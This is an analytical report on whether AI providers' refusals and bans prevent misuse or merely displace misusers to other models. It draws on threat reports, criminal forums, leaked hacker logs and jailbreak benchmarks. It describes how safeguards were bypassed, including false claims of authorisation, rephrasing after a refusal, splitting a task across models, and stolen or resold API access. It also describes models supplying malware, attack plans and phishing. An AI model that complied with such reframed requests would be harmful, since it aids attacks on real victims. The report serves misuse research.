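The same doubt applies to the Kenyan case, in which a single operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50. Many of them praised the energy secretary for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found the operator because OpenAI had passed on a tip about repeat offenders on ChatGPT. Whatever the order of events, the tip led to a second ban that Anthropic might not otherwise have made. The case shows that companies can refuse the same user without common rules or the legal duties to share information that some people propose. However, a tip can't stop a user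 from running a model on their own computer.

In a typical operation that uses several AI tools, a refusal removes one part. The dating-app network used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Another model suggested replies for the real people the network had hired, and a third edited pictures. Without Claude, the operators would have lost the conversations, the core of the business. But they already knew how to work with other providers, so replacing Claude would probably have been easier for them than for a scammer who had used only one chatbot.

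### Settling for less

A refused user who carries on with a worse tool is also displaced, but the refusal has done some good. Anthropic describes one such user, a researcher outside the US who spent weeks and thousands of messages using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Both belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models.

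Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and gave much less uplift than a stronger model would have. That would put the relative harm well below one. But this is Anthropic's own estimate, and it covers only what the researcher did on Claude. The researcher connected through a foreign server under an automatically generated username, so they could well have had an account with another provider too.

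There is also indirect evidence that substitutes are worse, or at least that users think so. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT when they could have used Chinese models without one. OpenAI says it cannot tell why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing American English, or perhaps the staff simply preferred it. Either way, they seem to have expected to lose something by switching. Since their posts got little or no engagement, switching might have made no difference to the harm.

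The "Stop News" operation offers a rough before-and-after comparison. It came from Russia, posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK, and originally used a lot of AI-generated images. OpenAI and Meta exposed it in 2024. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, later found that its use of these images had fallen drastically. When OpenAI caught the group on ChatGPT again, the group was mostly using it to write text, including scripts and prompts for videos that other companies' tools appear to have produced.

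The group may have produced fewer images because it decided that video worked better, not because of the bans. Its YouTube videos got about 255,000 views in total, while its main X account had 172 followers. OpenAI saw no sign that the videos spread any further.

### Carrying on with what they already had

Banned users keep what the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that lets the state intelligence service intercept communications across all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local computers with local models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban disrupted the design work but not the system in use.

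A group in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. When a test launch apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why, which suggests that it had no equally good help elsewhere. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, which it could still use after losing Claude's engineering help.

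*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Malware keeps working after a ban, whereas an intrusion that depends on the model for its next step stops, at least until the attacker connects another model. For most of these accounts, an early refusal would therefore probably have prevented more harm than a later ban.

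Some operations hardly needed the model. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, so refusing them would have had some effect, but they would still have had the centre and its staff.

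The same problem makes it hard to interpret a campaign that continues after a ban. OpenAI banned a small network that posted about the South China Sea and Philippine politics, and journalists at the Philippine news site Philstar later found some of the network's X accounts still active. The operators may have switched to another model, written the posts themselves or reused old material.

### The users nobody sees

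Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, so a user who simply gave up after a refusal would not appear among them. Anthropic describes nobody in its surveillance, biology or weapons cases who is known to have done so. In some cases, it does not report what the user did next. For example, the user who was recruiting informants in Syria asked Claude for help with covert interrogation. Claude declined, and Anthropic does not say whether the user got that help elsewhere.

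Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 1,000 users who would each have done the same amount of harm. It later catches 100 of them with new accounts and never detects the other 900 again. If 700 of those gave up and 200 switched to an open-weight model and did 60% as much harm there, the bans prevented 78% of the harm, even if the 100 who returned did as much as they would have without a ban. If only 100 gave up and 800 switched, the bans prevented 42%. The provider would see the same thing in both cases and could write the same threat report.

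Larger samples don't solve this. Guru and colleagues had far more cases than any threat report, but they chose accounts with enough detail to classify and did not follow them after the ban. Their sample of 832 accounts is also small compared with the 1.45 million that Anthropic banned for all reasons in half of 2025. They also treat each account as one actor, which would count anyone with several accounts, like the Bangladeshi operator, more than once.

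The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The researchers attribute this mainly to attackers using AI for more dangerous work, and say better detection may have contributed. Displacement could be another factor, though the study has no way to test this. If low-risk users found it easier to move to other models, those left on Claude would look more dangerous on average, even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

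The companies that publish these reports also have commercial interests. OpenAI's June 2026 report is about campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself, and it presents data centres as a foundation of US leadership. Anthropic already runs programmes that give vetted customers access to stronger models, and it uses its biology cases to argue for them. It also spends much of its report accusing Chinese competitors of copying Claude. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that their safeguards work and that laxer rivals pose the danger.

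The details that embarrass the companies deserve the most trust, because the companies had little to gain by publishing them. OpenAI disclosed that the Takaichi campaign went ahead anyway, and Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude complied when a user repeated a request it had refused. Claims that flatter the companies, such as Anthropic's estimate of how little the bird flu researcher gained, need more outside evidence.

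## Criminal forums, recovered chat logs and black markets for AI access

Security companies and government agencies can sometimes see what users do elsewhere after a provider refuses them. They read the forums where criminals swap advice, recover files from servers that hackers have used, and follow the trade in stolen accounts. On the forums, criminals often complain about refusals and talk of moving to open-weight models. But most of the hackers in the recovered files used closed models, which rarely refused them for long, and some used other people's accounts.

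### What criminals say about refusals

ReliaQuest (2026), a company that sells automated cyber defence, found that forum users routinely complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Another, commenting on GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, wrote that even the smartest model is useless to criminals who can't bypass its restrictions. ReliaQuest reports that criminals have come to prefer "uncensored" open-weight models, which rarely or never refuse, and names Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These models are weaker than the best closed ones, but forum users like them because they behave predictably, run privately and don't depend on a provider that might end the session halfway through.

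For an attack with many steps, a weaker model that never refuses can be more useful than a stronger one that sometimes does. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single failure ends it. A strong closed model that refuses 5% of the steps and gets the rest right completes the attack 36% of the time. A weaker model that never refuses but gets 3% of the steps wrong completes it 54% of the time, so the attacker gains by switching. Without refusals, however, the strong model would complete the attack every time, so the relative harm after switching is 0.54. Real attackers can retry failed steps, which would shrink both the gain from switching and the reduction in harm from refusals.

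Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that criminals of every skill level tried to run their own models, for much the same reasons, and were mostly disappointed. Forum users estimated that this would cost $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the quality of the model, and take three to twelve months of training. One seller of hacking tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive", while commercial models remained useful despite tighter restrictions. Many users instead discussed which commercial providers refuse least, which is also a form of displacement, but to another closed model.

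Both findings may be right, because Check Point studied January and February 2026, ReliaQuest published in June, and open-weight models improved in between. Two of the models that Check Point saw criminals installing, versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, came out in 2023, so some of the criminals' disappointment was with old software. The cost estimates also appear to include training, which someone who downloads a ready-made uncensored model doesn't have to do.

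Forum posts are a poor guide to how many criminals switch. People who get what they want from ChatGPT have little reason to post about it, and anyone selling an uncensored model has a reason to criticize the alternatives. The most capable criminals may not post at all. In January 2026 Check Point reported on VoidLink, sophisticated Linux malware that it first thought a team had built over several months. Files the developer had carelessly left exposed showed that one person had built it with a commercial coding assistant from ByteDance, producing over 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Nobody had detected the use of AI from the malware itself.

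Security companies also gain when readers fear AI-assisted attacks. ReliaQuest's announcement of its findings ends with an advertisement for its own AI defences. Check Point sells security products too, but commercial interest is unlikely to explain its finding that criminals struggle with local models, because that finding makes the threat look smaller.

### What hackers' own logs record

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on a user's instructions, keep logs on the user's machine. Hackers sometimes accidentally expose these logs. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on a large collection of them. Most of the hackers got the help they wanted despite the models' safeguards, often just by claiming that they owned the equipment or had permission to test it. Talos saw this across different companies'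 models.

This seems to conflict with Check Point's finding that jailbreaks were getting scarcer, with forum users warning each other that providers eventually close the accounts used to develop them. The kind of request may explain the difference. A hacker who asks for ransomware by name probably needs a jailbreak, but a plausible story may be enough to get a server scan, since honest security testers request those every day. A single provider's refusals do the least good on ambiguous requests like this.

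Some refusals did hold. One model refused when a Spanish-speaking hacker asked it to look for flaws in a small application that runs inside the messaging service Telegram. The hacker argued with it for a long time, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one attack, the hacker's AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. This is as clear a case of displacement as the platform for virologists. The refusal delayed the hacker, but there is no sign that it prevented anything.

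In another log, a person with little understanding of programming got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model objected more strongly as it became clear that the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already supplied the basic tool. It kept objecting, so the person had to argue with it each time the tool needed fixing. Novices who hunted for software flaws had similar trouble, because models frequently asked them for proof of authorisation.

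Talos found that novices could build tools that technically worked but could do little to improve them, while skilled hackers built highly effective tools. Refusals that interrupt the work therefore probably hinder novices most, because they can't finish it themselves.

According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers used mostly closed models. This is partly because Talos got the logs mainly from tools that connect to closed models. The collection would not include someone who runs an uncensored model at home and never exposes the files. A Talos researcher advised companies to distrust the models' safeguards and build their own protections, and Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products.

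### One attacker and more than 1,000 sessions

The most detailed record of a single attacker is OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. The owner of a hacked server found the attacker's working files on it and passed them to OALABS, a group that analyses malware. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies. The attacker was not an expert, and he often gave Claude only vague instructions and left it to find the weaknesses, write the exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and collect the data.

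In all those sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The attacker had presented everything as an authorised test, and when a model objected, he rephrased the request.

Counting by sessions, the models refused at most about 1% of this attacker's harmful use (d in the displacement formula), and even that is an overestimate because he got past the refusals. Whether he could have found an equally good substitute made almost no difference, because he hardly needed one.

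Counting sessions may understate how much was at stake in the few refusals. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the flags came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which is hard to pass off as security testing. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion, but the logs don't show that he made any money. Firmer refusals then might have spared the victims some harm, although he would still have had their data.

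The case involves one careless man and two models. Both models were at least a generation old by June, so newer ones may well refuse more. Stricter safeguards would also hinder more people doing honest work. OALABS, for example, ran into several policy violations when it used Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs.

Uren argues that the attacker could now easily automate his work to the same degree with an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). OALABS thinks that less restrictive models such as Kimi, another Chinese open-weight family, could probably do the same. These are informed guesses rather than test results. This attacker relied on the model for nearly everything he didn't know, so a weaker one would probably have hindered him more than it would hinder a skilled hacker.

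The four accounts differ in what they could observe:

| Source | Date | Evidence | Main route | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | January–February 2026 | Mostly forum posts | Closed models | Skilled criminals who don't post |
| ReliaQuest | June 2026 | Forum posts | Uncensored open-weight models | Criminals who are happy with closed models |
| OALABS Research | June 2026 | One attacker's files | Closed models | Everyone else |
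| Cisco Talos | August 2026 | Logs left exposed | Closed models | Careful hackers and people running models privately |

The logs are better evidence than the forum posts because they record what people did. They are only weak evidence that open-weight models are unpopular, since those models' users are the hardest to find. But they suggest that many hackers did not need a substitute in the first half of 2026, because closed models were still serving them.

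### Stolen and resold access

An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a company's model and bill the use to the key's owner, so anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a thriving black market in these keys, which attackers harvest from poorly secured open-source AI tools. One tool they regularly target is popular with people who live under national censorship, so some of the victims may have been trying to get around a block.

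Several of the hackers in these reports used other people's access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who attacked several victims using stolen keys. Some of the hackers Talos studied appeared to be using compromised company accounts. The OALABS attacker worked from a copy of a software developer's entire Claude installation. Help Net Security reports that he had other stolen copies in storage, which suggests that he did this routinely.

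In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a more organised trade. Relay software pools many accounts, sometimes from several AI companies, and spreads users' requests across them, which makes it harder for a provider to see what any one user is doing. Other programs open accounts automatically and exploit free trials. Google saw groups linked to China using or trying both kinds of tool. One group, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

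A ban removes one account from such a pool, and software can replace it. Some malware is also designed to keep working after a ban. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the victim's screen, and its operators can send it a new Gemini key if the old one stops working.

Buying resold access lets a user get around a ban or a regional block, but not the model's refusals, because reselling access doesn't change the model's safeguards. A banned user who buys access can therefore do roughly as much harm as before the ban, so relative harm stays close to one for as long as the access lasts. It could exceed one if the access comes from a stolen account belonging to a vetted security customer, for whom the model refuses less.

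Some sellers lie about their products. The makers of Xanthorox, an underground toolkit, advertised it as a bespoke, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts and projects behind it. Customers who believed the advertisement would have told a survey that they no longer relied on the big providers. Google could cut them all off from Gemini at once, though the sellers could still use other companies' models. Google also found that criminals in general struggle to build their own models. Check Point likewise notes that earlier AI services for criminals largely failed to deliver what they promised.

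### Why steal access when open-weight models are free?

People who steal access to closed models may do so because they consider them better than open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, but they may also have other reasons. The first explanation has some support. The forum users Check Point cited in early 2026 mostly said closed models were better, and one of the sign-up scripts that Google found was for premium accounts.

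One possible reason to steal access to a model is free computing. Open-weight models are free to download, but the machines that run a large one are expensive, and a stolen key comes with computing that somebody else pays for. Cisco told Axios that some hackers appeared to use compromised accounts instead of paying for their own computing. Such a hacker might be equally satisfied with a stolen account at a company that hosts open-weight models. Prices could help test this explanation. If stolen access to Claude sold for more than the same amount of use of a hosted open-weight model, free computing could not explain the difference.

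Anonymity is a weaker explanation for why criminals use closed models. A stolen account hides the thief's name, which is a good reason to steal an account rather than open one, but someone who runs a model at home reveals nothing to a provider. Anonymity matters more to an attacker who has no suitable machine and would otherwise have to rent one.

Attackers probably choose AI tools largely for convenience. The OALABS attacker seems to have taken working agents he found on computers, and there is no sign that he compared them with anything else. PROMPTSPY uses one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, so its makers evidently weren't seeking the most capable one. A phone can't easily run a large model, and calling Gemini meant they didn't have to run a server.

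The thefts therefore show that some criminals prefer closed models, with their computing and ready-made software, to open-weight models they could download for free, but not that the closed models themselves are more capable. A refused user loses the model, the computing and the software, so for now any advantage in these can mean that a user who switches to an open-weight model does less harm. But the advantage in convenience may not last long, because anyone can publish software that makes open-weight models easy to use in an attack.

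### Cheap open models in the attacks of late 2026

By November 2026 attackers had such software. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally for authorised testers that let AI models carry out much of an attack. Artex, the framework now getting the most attention, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

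Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency sells no security products, so its account is a useful check on those of companies that do. Its wording suggests that open-weight models and resold closed ones both work well enough for these attacks, but does not show which is more common or whether attackers turned to either because a provider had refused them.

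Nine months earlier, the forum users Check Point studied had found local models a burden. Better models and better software may both have contributed to the change, but the targets matter too. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough without giving a typical attacker any new capability. Finding a forgotten key or an unprotected service doesn't require the best available model, so attackers who switch to an open-weight model for attacks like these can probably do about as much harm as before. A well-defended target may still require a better model.

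Attackers may also move simple tasks off closed models first. In Anthropic's data on misuse, the use of Claude to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interprets this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses. They may instead have switched to cheaper models that write phishing emails just as convincingly.

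Providers can still act against resold access. Google suggests that they look for network traces of the relay services, which would help them find and close the accounts. They can't do this against a framework that runs on downloaded weights, so stopping those attacks depends on the victim's own defences. The NCSC considers nearly everything it has seen preventable with good security practice, and the current frameworks are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

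## Tests that put the same harmful requests to several providers

A user refused by one AI model can switch to another only if that model will serve them. Researchers check this by sending the same harmful requests to several models and grading the answers. Refusal rates differ greatly between models, and in several recent comparisons at least one model served nearly every request.

### How the tests work

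Testers use identical requests because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a test of 27 models by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, found that presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, even though the technical content was the same. If one model had received the research version and another the openly harmful one, the second would have looked much stricter just because of the wording.

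Testers also have to judge whether an answer would help. In the same test, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave more usable help than an ordinary web search. Roughly one in ten neither fully refused nor gave more help than a search would.

A good test includes harmless requests too, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of 56 models that combines the share of harmful requests each model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, as a determined user would.

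The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. Providers probably disagree more about ambiguous requests, which are harder to grade. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes an attempt to grade such requests in chemistry.

### How unevenly models refuse

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN asked ten popular chatbots for help planning violence, including school shootings and knife attacks. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

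In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak.

Providers still differ widely when testers use jailbreaks. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Cisco tested 15 closed models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest from November 2026 in which thousands of people attacked 24 models. The percentages below are the share of attacks that worked, and they can't be compared between rows because the attacks differed.

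| Test | Kind of attack | Strictest | Most willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | 8% (US models) | 94% (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
| Cisco | A single message | 2% | 65% |
| Cisco | A longer conversation | 8% | 88% |
| Gray Swan | One attempt in the contest | 0.3% | 11.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were released a day apart, but on Gray Swan's own test of jailbreaks for chemical weapons, attempts worked 1.4% of the time on Astra and 5.7% of the time on Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost to an attacker of reliably defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading closed models.

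Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open-weight did not determine whether it would comply with harmful requests. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi that anyone can download, ranked safest. However, a downloadable model's score applies only to the version its developer published. Two open models that other people had stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. NIST (2026) gives the same caveat for its finding that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 seems to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

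For some requests, users don't have to remove the safeguards. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by the British and American governments. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98–100% of tests across several dangerous subjects.

Strict providers sometimes fulfill harmful requests too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026. It got past the safeguards of all four and obtained a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans in Covert Tests* (2026). This suggests that a patient user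 may not need to switch providers. GAO randomly gave each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, so the results can't be used to rank the four.

### Average and lowest refusal rates

Refusal rates in the CCDH test varied so widely between chatbots that the average is misleading. *Study: 8 of 10 AI Chatbots Helped Teens Plan Violent Attacks* reports that the ten chatbots gave actionable help in 75.8% of 720 responses and refused outright in 18.9%. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* puts Claude's refusal rate at 68% and My AI's at 54%. If each chatbot gave a tenth of the responses, the other eight refused only about 8% of the time on average.

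The 18.9% is the chance of refusal for someone who picks one of the ten chatbots at random and gives up if it refuses. Most people don't pick at random, so an average weighted by popularity would be more realistic.

For someone who tries all ten chatbots, the relevant figure is the lowest refusal rate, which was zero because Perplexity always assisted. This user would always get an answer, though not necessarily a good one, even if the other nine chatbots refused every request and the average refusal rate were 90%.

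If all ten chatbots had refused 68% of requests, as Claude did, and had refused independently, a user who tried every one would have about a 98% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.68¹⁰). If they had all refused exactly the same requests, the chance would be only 32%. Refusal rates alone can't show which figure is closer. That would require knowing which requests each chatbot refused, and ideally what happened when the testers asked again.

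Gray Swan's contest gives a rough idea of how many attempts a persistent person would need. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, a contestant would need about 330 attempts on average against the strictest model and nine against the most willing. The overall success rate of 2.8% implies about 36 attempts, so someone who knew which model was weakest would need only a quarter as many. Public rankings of safeguards are useful to customers, but they also help such a person find the weakest model.

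Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some of the others may have barely tried, though all of them had chosen to enter a contest in breaking AI safeguards. A user who tries everything until something works is a useful worst case, but probably doesn't represent most people who meet a refusal.

### Models that refuse the whole task but help with its parts

A user may not need any single model to accept the full request. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes tests that combined leading models, which were capable but tended to refuse harmful tasks, with weaker models that refused less. With a leading model's help, every weak model succeeded more often than it or the leading models did alone.

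The leading model answers questions that require more skill but are harmless in themselves, and the weaker model does the part that a stricter model would refuse. Each model can behave exactly as its developer intended, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

A later paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found the same effect, but splitting up a task increased misuse of a strong model less for cybersecurity questions than for biology questions. A small model played the part of an attacker who didn't know the answer, so the gains roughly measure what the strong model contributed. They are a weaker guide to how much it would help experts, who already know some of the answers.

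Dividing a harmful task into smaller requests weakens a provider's refusal even when every provider refuses the full request. If ten companies all refused, a user who could only ask for the whole thing would get nothing, but one who can divide the work may get the difficult parts from any of the ten and do the rest with a downloaded model. The refusal still slows this user down, and the result may be worse than what one unrestricted model would have produced. But the user still gets much of the strong model's help that the refusal was meant to deny.

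Dividing the work takes some skill, so refusals of the full request may still stop many novices. But novices will need less skill if willing models get better at dividing tasks.

Providers have no easy way to stop a user from splitting a harmful task into innocent questions. They can look for patterns across a user's requests, but if the user spreads the questions over several companies, each company sees only a few of them. They can also refuse harmless questions on dangerous subjects, as Anthropic in effect did with Fable 5. This withholds more of the strong model's help from people who would misuse it, but also from honest scientists.

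### From a willing model to actual harm

Test results go out of date quickly. Grok 4.3 scored about 70 on the security company F5 Labs' index of resistance to attack. Its successor, Grok 4.5, scored 45, the lowest on the board in August 2026. The later Grok 4.7 is third with 93 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Several companies also said the CCDH test no longer described their products. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had newer models in place, according to Gizmodo.

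The same model can give very different results depending on how a company sets it up. When Cisco turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks over longer conversations fell by 45 percentage points.

The lowest refusal rate is especially unstable because it depends on a single model. One careless release can suddenly lower it, and a later fix doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A test of current products will miss those copies unless it includes older versions.

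Testers also differ from offenders. Testers have little to fear from a ban or a call to the police, and their job is to keep trying. An offender might give up sooner, or might have more time and a better cover story. CCDH's testers posed as 13-year-olds, which was useful for testing how chatbots protect children, but an adult planning an attack would probably present themselves differently.

Most of these tests end with the model's answer and don't measure whether it leads to harm. Reuters went further in 2025, when its reporters worked with the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding on phishing emails aimed at older people. Grok wrote one on request, while ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused openly fraudulent requests, according to Reuters' account in Carrier Management (2025). The reporters still obtained several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely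 to fool people. Those nine came from five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, even though both had mostly refused openly fraudulent requests.

The team sent nine emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% of them clicked. MediaPost reports that two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. International Finance points out that the test did not measure which chatbot deceives people best, and nine emails would be far too few to compare them. The clicks show that the emails could attract victims, but the volunteers gave up no bank details, so the test can't show how much money a scammer would have made. It also can't show how many people would have clicked on an email that a scammer wrote without a chatbot, because it included no such emails.

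## Capability gaps and uplift trials: what a refused user loses

A refused user who finds a willing model may still be worse off, because that model may be less capable. In hacking, the best open-weight models were roughly half a year behind the best closed ones by late 2026. The evidence on biology is thinner. Most of it compares people with an AI model to people without one, which is not the choice most refused users face.

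### How to measure a lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI researchers gave both kinds of model the same hacking tests, matched each open-weight model to the closed model it most resembled, and counted the months between the two release dates.

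They used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each checking one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. The 18 easiest suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, and the eight hardest usually take more than ten years' experience. A model got five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

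Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills into a whole attack. A range is a simulated computer network that the model has to work through without human help. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI averaged each model's progress over ten runs.

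On the narrow tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the range, The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The second open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than the headline lag of four to seven months suggests. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months. But on the range it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best models for hacking even when new.

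The range results matter most for users who want AI to carry out an attack from start to finish, but they are the weaker evidence because AISI has fewer ranges than tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. If planning was the problem, a skilled person could probably help it continue the attack.

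AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. The models' safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could do about 45 such tasks with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. For attacks that the weaker model can carry out and whose returns come from volume, a refusal could therefore push an attacker towards a better tool, and relative harm could exceed one. The attacker could have switched without being refused, but people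 don't always compare prices until they have to.

### Newer measurements

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a complete working exploit for a known flaw. CAISI had separately judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

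Scores of 32% and 76% can be consistent with a lag of only a few months. The best closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026 that a model a few months behind could miss most of the improvement.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of cybersecurity ability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, which scored 160. It ranked between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April (165). By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The method also differs from AISI's, so the figures don't show that the lag has grown since July.

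Open-weight models do better on general ability than on hacking. Epoch AI puts their average lag on its general index at four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

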